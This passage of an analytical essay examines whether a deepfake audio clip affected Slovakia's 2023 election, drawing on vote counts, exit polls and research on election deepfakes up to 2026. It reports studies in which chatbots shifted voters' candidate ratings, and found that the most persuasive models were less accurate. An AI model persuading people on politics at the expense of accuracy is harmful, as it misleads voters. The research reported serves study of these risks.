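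Among the returning non-voters who chose Smer, approval of Fico as leader was most strongly associated with their vote. Prices, national interests and the lesser evil also mattered. Cooperation with Russia had no statistically significant association with their vote.

Only 2% of all voters chose cooperation with Russia as the reason for their vote. Even among Republika's supporters, who chose it most often, the figure was 5%. This qualifies the argument in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that susceptibility to pro-Russian disinformation was central to understanding the result. The 2% is a minimum, because each person could give only one reason and some who answered "national interests" may have had Russia or Ukraine in mind. Sympathy for Russia may also have made Fico acceptable without being anyone's main reason to choose him. But the figure is hard to reconcile with an account that gives Russia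 more weight than prices or the last government's record. Soon after the vote, Good Authority's *The 2023 Slovak elections will likely impact Slovakia* also noted that domestic politics usually matters more to voters than foreign policy.

Research on Fico's comeback supports the same conclusion. Haughton, Cutts and Rybář commissioned a survey in the days after the election and found, in *A Narrow Path to Victory* (2025), that voters were receptive to Smer's message of strong, effective leadership and to policies aimed at particular groups. The abstract also cites the chaos of the previous government, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, but does not mention the clip. According to the earlier comparison with Poland, Fico treated the vote as a verdict on the four parties that had taken office in 2020, and promised order and higher pensions.

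A late event could probably still have moved many voters in the last week, but the polls suggest that few of them moved away from PS. The National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American organisation that supports democracy abroad, reported in *Slovakia's September 2023 Election* (2023) that about one voter in four was undecided going into the election, which gives some support to The Dial's figure of 30%. In Focus's last poll, by contrast, only 3.2% of respondents intended to vote but had not chosen a party. The agencies may have been measuring different things. Focus showed people a list of parties and asked which they planned to vote for, so somebody with a weak preference counted as decided.

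### The votes it would have taken

The state election commission's official record, *Zápisnica Štátnej komisie pre voľby a kontrolu financovania politických strán* (2023), gives Smer 681,017 votes and PS 533,136, a gap of 147,881. Each voter who switches from PS to Smer changes the gap by two, so the clip would have needed to cause about 74,000 switches to decide who came first. That is more than half of the roughly 130,000 views counted on Facebook and Instagram. If the clip instead kept PS supporters at home or brought out new Smer voters, it would have needed to affect about 148,000 people, more than the number of views counted.

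The counts are only a rough guide to the clip's audience, but even if the audience was much larger, the claim that the clip swung the election would still be hard to support. With those 74,000 votes, PS would have had about 607,000, so one in eight of its supporters would have had to switch to Fico's party within two days because of a recording that their own leader had publicly dismissed as nonsense. The two politicians who did most to spread the clip were also pro-Russian and probably had few PS supporters among their followers.

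The voting histories in the exit poll make such a large defection still less likely. More than three quarters of PS's voters in 2023 had chosen PS, OĽaNO, SaS or Za ľudí, a smaller party in the previous government, in 2020. Only about 10% of Smer's voters, or some 68,000 people, had done the same. If the 74,000 supposed defectors had resembled other PS supporters, about 57,000 of them would have been among those 68,000. More than four in five of the voters Smer took from those parties would therefore have had to be PS supporters until the last two days, although Smer had been attracting people disappointed by the previous government for much longer than that.

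### A much smaller margin for who could govern

The contest over who could form a government was closer. SNS won 166,995 votes, about 18,600 more than the 5% it needed. If that many of its voters had chosen other parties, its ten seats would have gone to the six other parties in parliament. Without SNS, Slovakia's seat formula gives Smer 45 seats and Hlas 28, a total of 73, three short of a majority. PS, OĽaNO, the Christian Democrats and SaS would have had 77. The formula divides the combined votes of the parties that clear the threshold by 151 to get a quota, then gives each party one seat per full quota and the leftover seats to the parties with the largest remainders. It reproduces the actual parliament when applied to the official votes.

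On election night it briefly looked as though this had happened. Focus's exit poll put SNS at 4.4% and out of parliament, and The Slovak Spectator reported that the same four parties could reach 77 seats. The count then showed that PS had neither first place nor this route to government, which may help explain why the result felt like a sudden reversal.

However, nothing ties the clip to SNS's success. The party averaged 5.7% in the last polls and received 5.6% of the vote, with no sign of a late surge. In both of their studies, Haughton and colleagues attribute its entry into parliament partly to the electoral system. Haughton, Pomorska and colleagues point specifically to the flexible lists, which let voters give preference votes to individual candidates.

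Republika was even closer to the threshold, only about 7,300 votes short. Had that many Smer voters chosen Republika instead, it would have entered parliament with eight seats, and Smer, Hlas and SNS would have had 73 between them, short of a majority. Hlas had ruled out governing with Republika, so Fico would have needed a different partner. A late move of 7,300 voters from Republika to Smer would have been enough to give his coalition its majority, and the polls are compatible with a much larger move.

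A small effect of the clip could have mattered most among Republika supporters, but even the direction of that effect is unclear. The clip might have persuaded them to unite behind Fico, or it might have kept them loyal to their own party, which had campaigned on the danger of fraud.

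## Did the forecasts come true, and was this a warning shot? 2024 to 2026

Forecasts based on the Slovak case often treated three claims as one: that deceptive deepfakes would become common in elections, that one would decide a national election, and that people would stop trusting genuine recordings. Any of these can come true without the others, and so far some have held up better than others.

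None of the three was new in 2023. Meneses (2021), in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, collected warnings that politicians, technologists and academics gave before that vote. In 2019 Matt Price of the security company ZeroFox asked people to imagine a deepfake released "two or three days before an election", which is when the clip appeared in Slovakia four years later. The law professors Chesney and Citron wrote that such forgeries were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later".

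Malicious deepfakes played almost no part in 2020. Meneses gives the warnings some of the credit, because they led platforms to write rules, California and Texas to pass laws, and the public to pay more attention. But Meneses also notes that a good forgery was still hard to make, and that selective editing and plain lies worked well enough. That would explain why malicious deepfakes were rare even if nobody had been warned.

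### How common election deepfakes became

Researchers who counted election deepfakes in 2024 found fewer than predicted. For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in Wired's worldwide tracker. They saw no intent to deceive in 39 cases, including one in which a candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Of the other 39, four were financial scams and 35 were attempts to deceive voters. They estimated that none of those 35 would have cost more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for example by hiring a voice actor.

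A tracker of this kind includes only cases that journalists noticed, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it may have many gaps. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund, begun in September 2023, had 133 entries. Kapoor and Narayanan were also assessing their own forecast, since they had publicly predicted that AI would not bring a flood of misinformation. Their comparison with "cheap fakes", meaning footage altered or misused without AI, is harder to attribute to gaps. The News Literacy Project found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-made content in misinformation about the American election. That ratio would be misleading only if AI fakes escaped detection much more often than cheap fakes, which is possible for the most convincing ones.

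The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) is part of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Before the British election of July 2024, it had found AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, TechInformed reported. It counted 27 viral items in that summer's European elections, 16 of them from the British campaign, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* (2024). For the American presidential race, it reported "far higher" but still "relatively moderate" volumes, in a passage quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024). Counts of viral posts leave out closed groups and chain emails, which is how some people received the Slovak clip.

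Meta published the lowest figure. Clegg (2024) reported in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections* that AI content made up less than 1% of the election-related and other misinformation that fact-checkers rated around that year's major votes. The share depends on what fact-checkers chose to examine, and Meta had an obvious interest in a reassuring number. Clegg also reported that Meta's image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of five leading American politicians in the month before the presidential election. Many of those requests were probably jokes, but there was ample demand for such images.

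The forecast looks more accurate from 2025 onwards. CETaS's review of that year's elections described scams, attempts to lower turnout, and fakes sophisticated enough to make debunking harder. In Hungary, the research institute Political Capital (2026) warned in April that AI videos attributing to politicians statements they never made could appear on platforms "without obstruction".

The fullest record comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had identified 33 advertisements made or enhanced with AI, with about $20 million spent on them. The totals rose to 164 advertisements and just under $80 million by early September, according to the group's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and to 220 advertisements and $137 million by 11 October, according to Solender's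 *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026). In the September count, Republican candidates and their allies were behind 80% of the advertisements, and 69% carried no notice that AI had been used.

The project calls its figures an undercount, because nobody can reliably spot undisclosed AI. They may also overstate the number of deepfakes. For example, one advertisement in the New York governor's race showed a Tooth Fairy who could no longer afford to pay children, and it did not fake the words of any real person.

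Many of the others do meet the definition, but they have little in common with the clip. In Texas, Republican Ken Paxton's campaign ran an AI-generated ad that showed his Senate opponent, James Talarico, rewriting Genesis to make God non-binary and drawing in a Bible with crayons. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, notes that the script drew on remarks Talarico had made, that the scene was implausible, and that a notice about AI appeared at the 20-second mark. The ad is similar to Republika's video of the fake Šimečka, which showed a disclaimer after fifteen seconds, and very different from an anonymous recording meant to pass with voters as evidence of a crime.

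Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, offer a reason why open use of AI prevailed. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, officials and, in India, the consultants and influencers who made the material. Indian creators often made the use of AI obvious to limit legal and reputational risk. An American campaign that has to put its name to an advertisement faces the same risks, but they would not have restrained whoever supplied "Gabika Ha".

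### Whether one decided an election

No deepfake is known to have decided a national election between 2024 and late 2026. The Alan Turing Institute told the British Parliament that AI content had not meaningfully affected results in 2024, because there was little of it compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed it often already agreed with it. In *AI-pocalypse Now*, an analysis for the Munich Security Conference, Carr and Köhler (2024) likewise judged AI disinformation less common and less effective than expected.

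Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* argues that it is as premature to dismiss the fears about 2024 as it was to raise them, because there is too little data for firm conclusions. That objection is fair, since these reviews mostly looked at what circulated, and hardly anyone measured what voters did after seeing it. The reviews can rule out widespread deepfakes, but they would have missed a small effect in a close race, and such an effect might have been missed in Slovakia too.

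The closest later parallel to the clip is a fake news bulletin imitating Ireland's national broadcaster, RTÉ, which circulated in the last days before the presidential election of 24 October 2025. It showed the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. The forgery was covert, timed for the end of the campaign, and could have kept her supporters at home. Connolly won with 63% of first-preference votes, a lead of more than 30 points. The bulletin therefore misled too few people to change the result, though the result can't tell us how many.

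Several of the main targets won in the midterms. McFall (2026), in *The 5 worst campaigns of the 2026 midterms*, reports that Talarico became the first Democrat elected to the Senate from Texas since 1988 and that Abdul El-Sayed won in Michigan. A political group had run an advertisement there that placed El-Sayed in a fabricated family photograph and at a board game with a "Death to America" card. In Georgia, a Republican group had shown Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments he never had. He won too, in what Bluestein (2026), in *Inside Jon Ossoff's two-year strategy to turn a Senate race*, called "a commanding victory".

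After the vote, the public broadcaster NPR published a review by Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Election results alone can't establish the headline's claim that the ads didn't sway voters. Democrats did well across the country, and a candidate who won comfortably might have won by more without the ads. Campaigns also aim their harshest ads at the opponents they fear most. AI ads accounted for little more than 1% of an estimated $10 billion in advertising, so the effect of even a successful one would be hard to detect. Still, Talarico's opponents attacked him with deepfakes for months, and he won a state that his party had not carried in a Senate race for 38 years.

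### Trust in genuine recordings

The third forecast has the oldest supporting example. In January 2019, soldiers in Gabon attempted a coup after a video of President Ali Bongo that they believed was fake. Bongo had not appeared in public for months, and Meneses notes that he later confirmed the video was real. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that a genuine photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris in Detroit was made with AI. So the liar's dividend exists as a tactic, but it is less certain that it works. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it on more than 15,000 Americans in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024). Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation regained some support when people had only read about it, but generally not when they had seen it on video.

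Those experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, before convincing video forgeries were cheap to make, so the protection that video gave may not have lasted. In a Utah Valley University study reported in KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*, viewers found deepfakes at least as credible as real recordings. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that when the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026, most of them also failed to identify AI-made images, audio or video, even their own.

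That gives people good reason to doubt what they see, but it does not show that they have begun to. The Utah viewers made the opposite mistake and believed the fakes. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported experts' fears that voters would start to doubt what is real, but these were opinions. Testing the forecast would require showing people genuine recordings year after year and asking whether they believed them. Nobody seems to have done this with voters in any country.

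### Chatbots that argue

While some researchers looked for the effects of fake recordings, others found that AI could shift voters' views without forgery. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature in December 2025, Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in their country, and had them rate the candidates before and after. In a sample of about 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 election, a chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Opposition voters shifted by around ten points in Canada and Poland, where the studies had about 1,500 and 2,100 participants.

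The same month, Science published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain across 707 political issues. Conversing with a model was roughly 40 to 50% more persuasive than reading a message it had written. The changes in training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

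A fake recording can give many people at once false evidence of something a politician did, but it loses most of its force when they learn that it is fake. A chatbot uses arguments and can answer each person's objections, so no single debunking undoes its effect. But it needs voters who are willing to talk to it. The participants in these studies had agreed to take part, while a campaign would have to find the other side's supporters and keep them talking. A shift of a few points on a rating scale is also not the same as a changed vote. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to what the clip did in Slovakia, but they do suggest that deepfakes should not be the only concern about AI and elections in 2026.

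### Was the clip a warning shot?

A warning shot, as used here, reveals a danger clearly enough to prompt action before the worst harm occurs. De Nadal and Jančárik do not use the term in *Beyond the deepfake hype*. Whether the clip qualifies depends on whether it showed a usable capability and a real attempt, did demonstrable harm, and prompted anyone to act.

It passes the first test because somebody cloned two voices well enough to fool some listeners, and politicians presented the result as real. In January 2024 a New Orleans magician needed only 20 minutes and a dollar to imitate Joe Biden's voice for a robocall telling New Hampshire voters to stay away from the primary, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that an impersonator could have done the same job. That is true, but the forger would have had to find one and rely on that person's silence.

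The case that the clip did harm is much weaker. It defamed two people, one of them a journalist whose work depends on her reputation, but the polls show no sign of a large election loss for PS. The clip may also have deepened some voters' belief that elections are rigged, but no survey isolated any such change.

The third test is the hardest to judge, because much happened after September 2023 and little of it can be traced to Slovakia alone. The best candidate is the change in Meta's rules. In January 2020 the company had announced that it would remove synthetic content likely to convince people that "a subject of the video" had said words they never said. That rule was not written for a forged soundtrack over still photographs. In February 2024 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, urged the company to cover audio as well, and in April Meta announced that it would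 label AI-made video, audio and images. The Slovak case had made the gap widely known, but the Board was ruling on an altered video of Biden, so the Slovak clip was at most a contributing cause.

The new rule would not have changed much in Slovakia either. Meta switched from removing such material to labelling it, unless it broke another rule, and Marček's post had kept circulating with a fact-checkers' label on it.

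Also in February 2024, technology companies at the Munich Security Conference signed the AI Elections Accord, a pledge to help keep deceptive AI content from interfering with that year's elections. They had a more recent example than Slovakia in the fake Biden call, which up to 20,000 people in New Hampshire had received a few weeks earlier, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. American regulators fined the consultant behind the call $6 million, while nobody in Slovakia faced a comparable penalty. A jury later acquitted the consultant of the criminal charges.

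In March 2024 the European Commission published election guidelines advising the largest platforms to label deepfakes clearly. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, had called deepfakes of politicians "an atomic bomb" that could change voters' preferences. Officials probably had the Slovak election in mind, since it was recent and inside the EU. The EU AI Act's legal duty to label deepfakes originated earlier, in a Commission proposal of April 2021.

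American states have passed the most legislation. Solender reports that by October 2026, four states prohibited some uses of deepfakes in political advertising and another 27 required disclosure. Congress had passed no law specifically on AI-made political advertisements. Levine and Savoia had pointed to Slovakia as a warning for Americans, but legislators also had a domestic example in the Biden call.

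In Slovakia itself, no law is known to have resulted from the affair. Ružičková, in *Concerns about disinformation and deepfake content are growing in Slovakia*, reported that 77% of Slovaks saw disinformation as a serious problem in February 2024, the highest share since the previous August. She linked the figure to the approaching presidential election and judged the country poorly prepared.

The best argument for taking the clip seriously is that it could be a useful warning even if it changed no votes. Slow fact-checking, patchy removal and the gap in Meta's rules were worth fixing either way.

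The case for repair runs into trouble when it rests on a claim that the clip swung the election. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that observers have overestimated AI's influence on election results, and that alarm can misdirect policy and lower trust in democracy. They had taken the same position in the reassuring 2023 article that De Nadal and Jančárik doubted, and the events of 2024 mostly support them. Daepp and colleagues found signs of such misdirection in the field. The word "deepfake" had led fact-checkers and officials to prepare for deceptive forgeries, while propagandists gained more from using AI to work in several languages and avoid detection.

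The overstated version of the Slovak story has persisted. Daepp and colleagues themselves mention a few exceptions to the quiet of 2024, fraudulent deepfakes that were "both used and considered impactful". One of their two sources is a 2023 article by Morgan Meaker, apparently the Wired piece on Slovakia. That piece came out three days after the vote, too early for anyone to know what effect the clip had had.
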